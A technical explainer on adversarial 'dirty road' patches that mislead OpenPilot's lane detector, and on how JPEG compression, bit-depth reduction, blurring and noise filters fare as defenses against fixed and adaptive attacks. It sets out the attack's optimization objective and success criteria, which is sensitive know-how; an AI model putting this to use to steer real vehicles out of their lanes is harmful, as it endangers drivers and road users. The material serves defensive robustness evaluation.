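# Image Filters as a Defense for Lane Detection, and the Adaptive Attacks That Test Them

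## How road patches mislead lane detection, and where a filter fits

A lane-centering system steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all sell cars with one. On the industry's scale it counts as Level 2 automation, meaning the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. Most of these systems detect the lane with a front camera, and the best of them use a neural network, called the lane detector, to find the lane lines in each camera frame.

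Neural networks that process images can be misled by patterns that look unimportant to a person, and someone who knows how a network works can compute such a pattern. Researchers call images with these patterns adversarial examples. In lane detection, the pattern can lie on the road surface and make the detector report a lane that bends to one side. One simple defense is to pass every frame through an image filter before it reaches the detector, in the hope that the filter spoils the pattern and leaves the lane lines intact.

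### From camera frame to steering wheel

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, runs on a dashcam and steers many ordinary car models. Security researchers often test it because its code is public. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) mainly uses version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

In that version, the camera supplies twenty frames a second. The software crops each frame to the road ahead and gives the lane detector an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The detector also receives 512 numbers that one of its middle layers produced on the previous frame. These act as a memory and steady the output, since lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second.

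The detector then outputs three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each line has 192 points spaced a metre apart, an uncertainty for every point and one confidence score, which makes 1,155 numbers per frame. The next stage fits a smooth curve (a third-degree polynomial) to each set of points. OpenPilot then computes the desired path by blending the predicted path with the midline between the two lane lines, giving more weight to whichever has the higher confidence.

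A controller turns the desired path into a steering angle. Once per frame, OpenPilot 0.7.0 used model predictive control to search for the steering that would keep the car closest to the path, given its speed and current steering angle. The final stage, actuation, runs a hundred times a second and can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° per step. The car moves, the camera takes its next frame from a slightly different position, and the loop starts again.

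OpenPilot no longer drives this way. In 2021 comma.ai began to ship driving models that don't use lane lines, and according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, from March 2026, the software still predicts lane lines but only displays them. We therefore can't infer much about a car running OpenPilot today from a result for version 0.7.0 alone. The old version still matters because Sato and colleagues measured the effects of filters on it.

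### The dirty road patch

A team at Tencent had earlier fooled Tesla's Autopilot with white stickers on a stretch of road that had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack could also succeed on roads with painted lines, where lane centering is supposed to work. Their dirty road patch looks like the patches that cover cracks in asphalt, with pale stains on top. The stains are grayscale and darker than the lane paint. In the main experiments, the patch is 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, and the stains can cover up to half of it. The real lane lines remain visible, so a human driver sees the same lane as before.

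The attacker uses gradients to optimize the pattern of the stains. A gradient describes how the attacker's objective changes, in direction and rate, when the brightness of each pixel changes slightly. The attacker computes the gradient by working backward through the network, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that furthers that objective, and repeats. Such attacks typically take thousands of rounds.

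Computing gradients directly requires white-box knowledge, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as full access to the network, including its architecture and weights, and to any defense around it. The attacker knows the distribution of any random numbers the defense will draw, but not their values. This assumption is fairly realistic for a car, because an attacker can buy or rent the same model and reverse-engineer its software, as the Tencent team did with Autopilot, and OpenPilot's code is public.

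The obvious objective would be the steering angle, but the controller's search does not pass useful gradients back to the image. Sato and colleagues therefore aim one stage earlier, at the desired path. Write ρₜ(d) for the sideways position of that path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) for its slope there. The attack pushes the sum

Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

up to send the car to the left, or down to send it to the right. A separate penalty, with a weight λ, keeps the stains faint. The controller needs no tampering at all: it follows the desired path correctly, and the path leads out of the lane.

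An attack counts as successful if the car deviates by 0.735 m on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, in less than 2.5 seconds. Each distance is the gap between a centered car and the lane line, which is (L − C)/2 for a lane of width L and a car of width C. The figures assume a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors, in lanes 3.6 m wide on highways and 2.7 m wide on local roads. The time limit is an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard, from a California drivers' handbook. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use three seconds, but Sato and colleagues chose the shortest figure to avoid overstating the attack. Later work has kept these criteria. For example, *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of how shadows, tire marks and road damage disturb lane detectors, applies the same 0.285 m and 2.5 seconds to OpenPilot.

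For the main test, Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each once to the left and once to the right. With the default penalty (λ = 10⁻³), the attack succeeded in all 80 scenarios, after 0.887 seconds on average. The stains changed the road surface's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.033 on average and by 0.200 at most. A penalty ten times as strong cut the average change to 0.018, and the attack still succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios.

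In these 80 scenarios, software drew the patch into recorded frames and calculated where the car would have gone. No real car drove over a printed patch in the study. The closest experiments each tested only part of the attack: they used a driving simulator, a printed road at 1:12 scale in front of the real dashcam, and a Toyota Camry whose lane-detector output the researchers replaced with output from an attacked simulation. The Camry hit cardboard obstacles beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones.

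### Why one fooled frame achieves almost nothing

A single misread frame is nearly harmless because the steering angle can change only so fast. It can change by at most 0.25° per step, with five steps between frames, so even if the controller commands 90°, the steering moves by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph (72 km/h), this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

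A long run of misread frames moves the car much farther, because each frame adds 1.25° to the steering angle and the car's heading keeps turning as the angle grows. If the steering stays at its limit throughout, a rough calculation from the same figure gives a deviation after n frames of 0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²). After ten frames, that is about 12 cm. After fourteen frames, or 0.7 seconds, it is about 30 cm, which is enough to leave the lane on a local road. The average success time of 0.887 seconds is about eighteen frames, which suggests that the patches hold the steering fairly close to its limit for most of that time.

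A filter does not need to correct every frame, because the controller will start to steer back once the detector reports the true lane often enough. But a filter that corrects only a few scattered frames may not change where the car ends up.

The frames also depend on one another. Once the car has turned slightly right, the camera sees more of the right side of the road and views the patch from a new angle, so the recorded drive no longer matches what the camera would capture. For each frame in turn, Sato and colleagues calculate the car's new position with a simple model of vehicle motion and warp the recorded frame to fit it. Their method succeeded in 100% of scenarios with a 36 m patch area and 66% with a 12 m area. A simpler attack, which optimized the patch over many random viewpoints within a single frame (a use of expectation over transformation, or EOT), succeeded in 50% with 36 m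 and none with 12 m. Anyone who tests a filter on recorded frames needs some equivalent of this warping, or a simulator.

For the same reason, accuracy on individual frames is a poor measure of safety. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, evaluated four types of lane detector and found that conventional scores do not reflect robustness in end-to-end driving. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) proposes instead measuring the car's largest distance from the lane center during a continuous run in which the detector's output steers it. Frame-level results can also overstate the danger of an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks caused misdetections more than 70% of the time but did not affect a full driving system with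 tracking, planning and control.

### Where the filter goes

A filter sits between the camera and the lane detector. The car computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x), where x is the frame, g is the filter and f is the detector. The filtered frame g(x) should look much like x. The steps that fit curves, compute the desired path and control the car do not change.

Filters appeal mainly for practical reasons. In *Feature Squeezing*, an early study of such transformations for image classifiers, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) looked for "simple and low-cost" defenses that change the input and leave the model alone. The main alternative, adversarial training, retrains the network on attacked examples, which by their account at least doubles the resources needed for training. An engineer can write a JPEG filter in a few lines of code with an existing image library and put it in front of any detector, including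 a finished product from a supplier. For these reasons, Sato and colleagues chose five filters: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, added Gaussian noise, median blurring and reconstruction by an autoencoder. The autoencoder is itself a network that needs training, but none of the filters requires retraining the lane detector.

However, the filter alters every frame, and nearly all the frames a car sees show ordinary road. Blur or compression strong enough to break up a stain may also damage a worn lane line. An evaluation therefore needs both the attack success rate and the benign success rate, which is the share of attack-free scenarios in which the car stays in its lane with the filter on.

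### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The attack success rate depends heavily on which patch the tester uses. A fixed attack is one that the attacker optimizes without the filter and then runs against the filtered system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the filter works and includes it in the optimization. Write P for the patch, x(P) for the frames with the patch in view, and J for the attacker's objective:

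- Fixed: choose P to maximize J(f(x(P))), then test that P on f(g(x(P))).
- Adaptive: choose P to maximize J(f(g(x(P)))), and test it on the same system.

If a filter cuts the success of a fixed attack from 100% to 30%, it may have removed whatever misled the detector, or it may have shifted the pattern just enough that slightly different stains would still work as well as the old ones did. Testing with a fixed attack can't distinguish these two cases. An attacker who can extract the detector from a car can presumably extract the filter too.

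Research on image classification shows how tests can overstate a defense's robustness. Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defense, and wrote that robustness against an adaptive attacker needed further investigation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The inventors had often reused an attack designed for some other defense, and a weak adaptive attack can mislead a tester almost as badly as one that ignores the defense. Some filters make a strong adaptive attack harder to build because operations such as rounding have no useful gradient, but an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation, a technique called BPDA.

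### Faint noise and visible stains

The hope that these filters would work comes from image classification, where the typical attack adds noise too faint for people to notice. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that such noise would make an image less like those JPEG compression produces, and that compressing it again might reverse this. This often worked to a large extent for changes of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, but compression recovered very little at 5/255 and 10/255.

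On the same scale, the dirty road patch averages about 8/255 and peaks at 51/255. The comparison is loose, since a lane detector is not a classifier and the stains cover only part of the frame, but it places the patch in the range where JPEG had already stopped helping. Sato and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch may be why all five filters they tested gave weak results. The stains are visible, but people take them for dirt. In a survey of 100 drivers, fewer than 15% said they would take over the steering 2.5 seconds before an attack at the default setting succeeded.

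A printed patch must also remain effective after printing, image capture and changes in lighting, before any filter is applied. In the 1:12 scale test, the patch went through an office printer and the dashcam's lens and sensor, and the system's steering command was 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° predicted by the digital version. The command stayed above 20° in all twelve lighting conditions, from near-darkness to overcast midday. Sato and colleagues had also blurred the patch during optimization to allow for a slightly out-of-focus camera, so even their attack on an undefended system was partly prepared for a blurring filter.

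## JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction both discard information by rounding. JPEG rounds the strength of patterns inside small blocks of the image, and bit-depth reduction rounds the value of each pixel. Whether a stain survives depends on its size and how much brighter it is than the road. It also depends on the road's exact brightness, which makes the effect of these filters hard to predict.

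### How JPEG rounds an image

A JPEG filter compresses the frame and immediately decompresses it. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G and B) into one brightness value and two color values. Brightness is a weighted average, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Most encoders then halve the resolution of the color values horizontally and vertically, because people notice fine detail in brightness more than in color. The stains on a dirty road patch are gray, so only the brightness values matter for them.

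The encoder then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It subtracts 128 from every brightness value and applies the discrete cosine transform, which turns the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one fixed wave pattern. The first equals eight times the difference between the block's average brightness and 128. The others measure patterns that range from gradual shading across the block to narrow stripes. Up to this point, the encoder could still recover the original pixels, apart from tiny rounding errors and the color detail lost earlier.

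Most of the loss comes in the next step. A quantization table holds one number q for each coefficient F. The encoder divides F by q and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies by q again:

F′ = q × round(F/q)

Any coefficient smaller than half its table entry becomes zero, which removes its pattern from the block. The entries are mostly larger for fine patterns, so fine detail tends to disappear first. The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a compact file without loss, so this step does not affect the filtered image.

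### What the quality setting does

The user controls the loss with a quality setting Q, from 1 to 100. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from the JPEG library libjpeg, converts it into a percentage S:

- S = 5000/Q for Q below 50
- S = 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more

The encoder multiplies every entry of a standard table by S/100 and rounds the result. At quality 50, S is 100, so the table is unchanged. The copy of the file published by ROS, a robotics software project, includes this table. The first brightness entry, which applies to the block's average, is 16, and the others range from 10 to 121.

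The code can also cap the entries at 255, which keeps the file within baseline JPEG, the simplest version of the format. The table below assumes this cap and lists the six settings that Sato and colleagues tried on OpenPilot, plus quality 75 for comparison. Because the first coefficient is eight times a brightness difference, an entry of 80 rounds the block's average in steps of 10 gray levels. The last column shows how far the narrowest vertical stripes JPEG can represent must rise above and fall below the block's average to survive.

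| Quality | Scale S | Entry for average brightness | Step in gray levels | Faintest narrow stripes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5000% | 255 (800 without the cap) | 31.9 | ±22.5 |
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 10 | ±22.5 |
| 20 | 250% | 40 | 5 | ±13.5 |
| 30 | 166% | 27 | 3.4 | ±8.9 |
| 40 | 125% | 20 | 2.5 | ±6.7 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 2 | ±5.4 |
| 75 | 50% | 8 | 1 | ±2.7 |

### A strong stain and a faint one

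At its default setting, the dirty road patch changes the brightness of the road by 51 levels at most and by about 8 on average. Take asphalt at level 100 and a stain at level 151, each filling whole blocks. At quality 1, the arithmetic is:

- Asphalt: 8 × (100 − 128) = −224. Divided by 255, this is −0.88, which rounds to −1. The decoder returns 128 − 255/8, or about 96.
- Stain: 8 × (151 − 128) = 184. Divided by 255, this is 0.72, which rounds to 1. The decoder returns 128 + 255/8, or about 160.

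After filtering, the stain stands out more, at 64 levels brighter than the road instead of 51. Most of the detail inside the blocks is gone, because every entry in the quantization table is 255 at this setting and a pattern survives only if its coefficient is at least 128. The filtered frame looks like a mosaic of mostly flat squares.

The result depends on whether the encoder caps quantization table entries at 255. According to documentation in the repository of Skia, Google's graphics library, entries can exceed 255 at very low quality, but other code there always caps them. With an uncapped entry of 800, both coefficients in the example would round to zero, and road and stain would both come back at level 128. So would any block with an average between about 78 and 178, which covers much of an ordinary road scene. Two encoders set to quality 1 can therefore filter an image very differently.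 A JPEG file contains its own quantization table, so a tester can check which table was used.

JPEG compression at quality 50 preserves a faint stain at level 108 on asphalt at level 100, returning both levels exactly. Quality 10 changes the asphalt to 98 and leaves the stain at 108, which makes the stain slightly stronger. At quality 1, both levels become 96 and the stain disappears. A stain at 112 on asphalt at 104 disappears already at quality 10, because both levels become 108.

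Rounding explains this. Suppose a stain is d levels brighter than the road and the filter rounds brightness in steps of s, where d is smaller than s. If the road's brightness is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the stain ends up one full step brighter than the road with probability d/s and otherwise merges with it. At quality 10, where the step is 10 levels, a stain of 8 levels becomes 10 levels brighter than the road in 80% of cases and disappears in 20%. At quality 1, where the step is 32 levels, it becomes 32 levels brighter in 25% of cases and disappears in 75%. The average contrast is still 8 levels at both settings, so rounding does not weaken faint stains in general.

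If d is larger than s, the stain cannot merge with the road. A stain of 51 levels that fills its blocks therefore keeps a contrast of at least 32 levels at every JPEG setting in the table.

Actual stains are less regular. Farther up the road, they may appear smaller than a JPEG block, and the optimized pattern also contains fine detail that JPEG does remove. We can't calculate how much the attack depends on that detail without running the detector on filtered frames.

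### Why researchers expected JPEG to work

Most image classifiers are trained on JPEG images, so they may behave arbitrarily on other images. Dziugaite and colleagues hoped that JPEG compression would bring an attacked image closer to the kind the classifier was trained on.

One study tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on a network trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object. On unaltered images, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. An attack that changed each pixel by 1/255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would help, the researchers took the changes JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. This did not help at all, so the recovery depended on where JPEG made its changes.

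*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) gives a driving example in which a network classified an altered photo of a stop sign as a 100 speed limit sign, and JPEG compression restored the right label. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared the two methods and concluded that both helped mainly by suppressing fine detail (high-frequency content).

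Neither explanation applies well to a road patch. A camera photographs the patch along with the rest of the road, so the frame is a real photograph, and there is less reason to expect it to fall outside the range of images the detector was trained on. The attacker also doesn't have to rely on fine detail, since the stains can be broad and visible.

### Rounding each pixel to fewer bits

An ordinary image stores each color channel of a pixel in 8 bits, giving 256 levels from 0 to 255. Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer levels. Write x for the channel's value on a scale from 0 to 1, and b for the number of bits to keep. The filter computes

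g(x) = round(x(2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

and the software then converts the result back to the usual scale of 0 to 255. The frame keeps its format, but each channel now takes only 2ᵇ different values, spaced 255/(2ᵇ − 1) apart. Sato and colleagues tried every depth from 7 bits to 2. The table shows what happens to a stain of 51 levels on two roads of different brightness.

| Bits | Levels per channel | Step | Road at 100, stain at 151 | Road at 60, stain at 111 |
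|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 2.0 | 100 and 151 | 60 and 110 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 101 and 150 | 61 and 109 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 99 and 148 | 58 and 107 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 102 and 153 | 68 and 119 |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 109 and 146 | 73 and 109 |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 85 and 170 | 85 and 85 |

The stain keeps nearly all its contrast at 4 to 7 bits. At 3 bits it loses more than a quarter, but it can't disappear, because the step between levels is still smaller than the original contrast of 51. At 2 bits only the levels 0, 85, 170 and 255 remain. Road at 60 and stain at 111 both become 85, so the stain vanishes. On the brighter road, the road goes from 100 to 85 and the stain from 151 to 170, which raises the contrast from 51 levels to 85. Bit-depth reduction could therefore erase a patch in shade and strengthen the same patch in sunlight, or the reverse.

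Two-bit rounding can also make a stain look more like paint. The stains are darker than the lane lines, but with paint at 200 and a stain at 151, the filter rounds both to 170, so the detector can no longer tell them apart by brightness.

Xu and colleagues introduced bit-depth reduction as a defense, but used it to detect attacks. They reasoned that images contain far more possible pixel values than a classifier needs, and that the extra values give an attacker more ways to alter an image. Rounding merges many slightly different images into one. Their system ran the classifier on both the original and the rounded image, and flagged the input as an attack if the two predictions differed too much. Combined with smoothing filters, it detected 85% to 98% of fixed attacks, depending on the image collection, with false alarms on around 5% of normal images. At twenty frames a second, that would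 be about one false alarm every second. The lane-detection tests leave out this comparison and give the detector only the rounded frame.

Bit-depth reduction works best against small changes to an image. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) used 3 bits and, as a separate defense, JPEG compression at quality 75 to remove small variations in pixel values. In a reply to Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker who accounts for the rounding must make larger changes, but that these can still be small.

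Rounding has no useful gradient, so JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction can seem stronger than they are against a simple adaptive attack. In *DRIFT* (2025), better adaptive attacks on image classifiers reduced accuracy behind a JPEG filter to nearly zero.

### What happens to the lane lines

A painted line is typically about 10 cm wide, and it takes up fewer pixels the farther away it is. JPEG is hardest on these distant parts. Consider a worn vertical line one pixel wide, at level 150 on asphalt at 100, running through the middle of a block:

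- Quality 50 returns the line at about 147, with the asphalt beside it between 95 and 107.
- Quality 10 returns a smooth bump about four pixels wide with a peak of 116, while plain asphalt comes back at 98. The contrast has dropped from 50 levels to 18.
- Quality 1 returns a flat block at level 96, exactly like the asphalt around it. The line has gone.

A broad stain of almost the same brightness, 151, becomes stronger at quality 1. This undermines the defense, because the filter preserves wide shapes better than narrow ones, and lane lines are among the narrowest things on the road. A line four pixels wide survives in a blurred or blocky form, so the car may still detect the nearby part of its lane but lose the part ahead. Yellow lines lose their color before their brightness, because when color is stored at half resolution, each color block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the frame.

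Quality 1 can also add false edges. A block with an average brightness just below 112 decodes to 96, while one just above decodes to 128. Asphalt near that level becomes a patchwork that changes from frame to frame as the road moves past the fixed grid of blocks.

Bit-depth reduction treats each pixel separately, so whether a line survives depends on contrast and overall brightness, and its width matters only indirectly. At 2 bits, a faded line at 120 on asphalt at 100 disappears because both become 85. Even fresh paint can disappear on a bright surface, since concrete at 140 and paint at 200 both become 170. In the distance, a single pixel covers both paint and asphalt and takes a level between the two. With paint at 200 on asphalt at 100, the line ends abruptly once the paint fills less than about 28% of each pixel. Gradual shading, such as the soft edge of a shadow, turns into hard-edged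 bands that might resemble markings. At 5 bits or more, no level moves by more than about 4, so clear markings should be nearly unaffected.

Studies of other vision tasks suggest the quality level at which JPEG compression starts to hurt performance. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) cites earlier work on four tasks, including object detection and depth estimation, in which models tolerated moderate compression but did notably worse below quality 15. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for software that tracks motion between frames, uses quality 25 as its mildest JPEG setting and quality 7 as its most severe. By either standard, qualities 1 and 10 are harsh compression for lane detection.

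*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction on three lane detectors. In the attack, sunlight passes through openings in a canopy and draws bright false lines on a shaded road. JPEG quality 1 was the most effective setting, but more than half of the false lines still fooled the detectors, and the paper expects compression that heavy to harm lane keeping. It judges quality 30 or higher more suitable for normal driving. False lines are especially hard to filter out because they have the same shape as real ones.

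Milder compression seems compatible with driving. *OASIS* (2026) describes a system that compresses video between a vehicle's cameras and its processor, continually adjusting the compression to suit the task. The system reduced the data about sixfold while accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. But mild compression also leaves broad stains almost unchanged, as the tables show.

### The time budget

OpenPilot's lane detector receives a frame every 50 milliseconds. The filter, the detector and the controller all have to run within that time, and any delay the filter adds also delays the steering response.

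By a rough count of operations, both filters should fit within the time available for each frame. A frame of 512 by 256 pixels has 2,048 blocks of brightness values and, at half resolution, another 1,024 blocks of color values. A simple version of JPEG's transform takes 1,024 multiplications per block to compress and the same number to decompress. The total is about 6.3 million multiplications, or 6 milliseconds on a processor that manages a billion a second. Common JPEG libraries use faster methods that need far fewer, though packing and unpacking the file also takes some time. Bit-depth reduction takes even less computation. The software can store the result for each of the 256 possible values in advance, then look up each of the frame's 393,216 channel values, which takes less than a millisecond at the same speed.

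These figures assume that the filter runs after OpenPilot has cropped the frame. Filtering the full camera image first would take longer, in proportion to its size. A test on recorded frames won't reveal any delay, because the software has no time limit for processing each one. The timing must be measured separately on the car's own computer, with the detector running, and the slowest frames matter more than the average.

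## Blurring the frame and adding noise

A blurring filter recomputes each pixel from the pixels around it. Whether a mark on the road survives depends mainly on its size in the frame, which works against the defense because a painted lane line is about 10 cm wide, while a dirty road patch is 5.4 m wide. A noise filter adds a small random change to every pixel, which is meant to disrupt attacks that rely on a delicate pattern.

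### Median filter and Gaussian blur

A median filter takes a window of n by n pixels around each pixel, sorts the values in it and keeps the middle one. For pixel i,

g(x)ᵢ = median of xⱼ over all pixels j in the window around i

A median filter outputs an unusual pixel value only if similar values fill about half the window. It therefore removes small specks completely but keeps the edge between two large areas sharp. Sato and colleagues took this filter from Xu and colleagues and tried square windows 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide.

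Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count for more:

g(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ xᵢ₊ⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(−|j|²/2s²)

The sum runs over the positions j in the window, |j| is the distance from the center in pixels, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. The number s sets how far the blur spreads.

The table shows the difference on a single row of pixels, with asphalt at level 100 and a painted line at level 200. Both filters use a window of 5 pixels.

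| Filter | Line 2 pixels wide | Line 3 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 200, 200, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 200, 200, 200, 100, 100 |
| Median | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 200, 200, 200, 100, 100 |
| Gaussian blur, s = 1 | 105, 130, 165, 165, 130, 105 | 105, 130, 170, 189, 170, 130, 105 |

Any five neighboring pixels contain at most two pixels of the narrow line, so the median is always asphalt and the line disappears. A window centered on any pixel of the wider line contains all three of its pixels, so the median there is paint and the line stays unchanged. Gaussian blur erases neither line, but it lowers the narrow one's brightness from 100 levels above the asphalt to 65 and spreads the difference over the pixels on either side.

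In a full frame, a vertical line w pixels wide fills w × n of the n² pixels in a window centered on it. The line disappears when w is less than about half of n.

### Which part of the lane each window removes

A line of width W at distance d from the camera appears

w = fW/d

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. OpenPilot's current code sets f to 910 for an input of 512 by 256 pixels, and the figures below assume that version 0.7.0 used the same value. A 10 cm line is then 13 pixels wide at 7 m, 4.6 pixels at 20 m and 2.3 pixels at 40 m.

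Lane lines lean toward a point on the horizon, which makes them easier to erase than vertical lines. If the camera is 1.2 m above the road and a line is 1.8 m to one side (half the width of a highway lane), the line rises two pixels in the frame for every three it moves sideways, so its vertical thickness is only two-thirds of w. The median filter then erases the line when w is less than about three-quarters of n.

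| Window | Vertical line disappears beyond | Highway lane line disappears beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 36 m | 24 m |
| 10 pixels | 18 m | 12 m |
| 15 pixels | 12 m | 8 m |
| 20 pixels | 9 m | 6 m |

The highway line only enters the side of the frame about 6.4 m ahead of the camera, so a 20-pixel window removes all of it and a 15-pixel window leaves less than 2 m. Even with the smallest window, the visible paint ends 24 m ahead, which the car covers in 0.8 seconds at 65 mph (105 km/h). Less of a broken line remains because its dashes are also short in the frame. A 3 m dash that starts 30 m ahead is about 3 pixels tall. Where the paint is gone, a detector may still infer the lane from the edge of the road or from earlier frames.

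By the same formula, the patch is about 700 pixels wide at its near edge, 7 m ahead, which is wider than the frame. At the far end of the longest patch, 43 m ahead, it is still 114 pixels wide. The stains on it are smaller, and a median filter removes the finest of them. But a stain half a meter wide and 2 m long, starting 10 m ahead, is about 40 pixels wide and 18 pixels tall. The 20-pixel window, which is large enough to erase the whole highway line, doesn't remove the middle of this stain.

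Gaussian blur has a similar bias. If the blur has standard deviation s, the center of a long, straight line of thickness t keeps a share 2Φ(t/(2s)) − 1 of its contrast, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With s = 2 pixels, the highway line keeps 79% of its contrast at 10 m, 47% at 20 m and 25% at 40 m. At 20 m, the blur cuts the contrast between fresh, bright paint and the asphalt from 100 levels to 47, but it cuts the contrast of a stain half a meter wide and 3.5 m long only from 51 levels to about 49, so the two end up about equal.

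Blur is also a poor defense against false lines. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, bright stripes roughly 6 to 36 cm wide consistently fooled all three lane detectors. Ordinary lane markings fall within that range, so a median window large enough to erase such a stripe will usually erase the lane paint beside it too. Median blur left nearly all the stripes effective in that study.

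Median filters with large windows are also slow. For each of the frame's 393,216 channel values, a simple filter with a 20-pixel window reads 400 values, or 157 million in total. At a billion reads per second, reading alone takes three times as long as the gap between frames. Faster methods update a running count of the values in the window as it slides. Gaussian blur needs less computation because the software can blur all the rows first and then all the columns.

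### A pattern already prepared for blur

To allow for camera blur, Sato and colleagues computed the patch during optimization as

P = blur(B + Δ)

where B is a plain asphalt color and Δ is the stain pattern. The optimizer only ever tries the blurred version on the detector, so it gains nothing from detail that the blur removes. The researchers blurred the gradients as well, which gives neighboring pixels similar updates and favors smooth shapes.

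Two successive Gaussian blurs of widths s₁ and s₂ act like a single blur of width √(s₁² + s₂²). If a filter blurs the frame as strongly as the optimizer blurred the patch, the total blur is only 41% wider than the optimizer's. The two blurs match at only one distance, because the optimizer's has a fixed size on the road and the filter's has a fixed size in the frame. A blur that spreads 5 cm across the asphalt covers 6.5 pixels at 7 m but only about 1 pixel at 43 m. A filter should therefore disturb the far end of the patch most, which is also where the filter does the most damage to the lane lines.

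Another test suggests that the attack does not depend on exact pixel positions. Sato and colleagues disturbed the simulated car's position at every control step, so that its path differed by an average of 1 m from the one used to optimize the attack. The stains fell on different pixels, but the attack still succeeded in 95% of scenarios. This is only indirect evidence about blurring, because a median filter changes the stains' shapes rather than their positions.

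*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a more selective filter, Local Gradient Smoothing, against an adversarial patch aimed at a driving model. The filter blurs only regions where brightness changes sharply, and other patch defenses would have added much more delay. After filtering, the local change in brightness was still 10.3 times as large in the patch region as in the background. The paper attributes this to its optimizer, which prepares the patch for the worst surroundings it might meet, but the filter's settings suggest a simpler explanation, that the blur was too weak. It used s = 0.2 with a 3-pixel window. If s is in pixels, as is usual, each adjacent pixel gets a weight of about four millionths, which changes practically nothing, so the test reveals little about stronger blurs. In lane detection, a stronger version would tend to blur the lane lines first, because fresh paint has sharper edges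 than the darker stains.

### Why noise leaves a broad stain visible

A Gaussian noise filter computes

g(x) = x + ε

where ε holds an independent random number for every pixel and color channel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Sato and colleagues varied σ from 0.001 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The 255 steps between the lowest and highest gray level span 2 units on that scale, so multiplying σ by 127.5 converts it to levels:

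- σ = 0.001 is 0.13 levels.
- σ = 0.01 is 1.3 levels.
- σ = 0.1 is about 13 levels.

The weakest noise setting is smaller than the rounding error in any 8-bit image, which is about 0.3 levels, so it can hardly disturb an attack. The strongest setting makes the frame visibly grainy.

At the strongest setting, the noise hides a faint stain 8 levels brighter than the road if we look at only one pixel. Averaging over 100 pixels, a 10-by-10 patch, divides the noise's standard deviation by 10, to 1.3 levels. The difference between the average of 100 stain pixels and the average of 100 plain road pixels has a standard deviation of 1.8 levels, and the stain's 8 levels are more than four times that. Lane detectors can average in this way because their early layers compute weighted sums over small neighborhoods, and later layers combine these sums over larger areas.

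Lane lines stay visible for the same reason. A distant piece of line 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long has 40 pixels, so the noise in its average is 2 levels, far less than the contrast of fresh paint. Noise of this strength therefore removes little information about the lane or the stains. If it changes the car's path, the grain is probably causing errors in the detector.

Noise also averages out over time. The filter draws new noise for every frame, while the stains push the desired path in the same direction in every frame. If the errors the noise causes are independent between frames, averaging over the eighteen or so frames of a typical attack reduces them to about a quarter of their size. An attacker can also average over many random draws while optimizing the patch.

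### Noise at run time and noise in training

If noise is added only at run time, the detector sees a kind of image it was not trained on. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain why this matters for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. In an image with many pixels, independent changes add up, so a noisy copy is almost never close to the original. With moderately strong noise, the sets of natural and noisy images barely overlap, so a network trained only on clean images may not have learned to recognize noisy ones.

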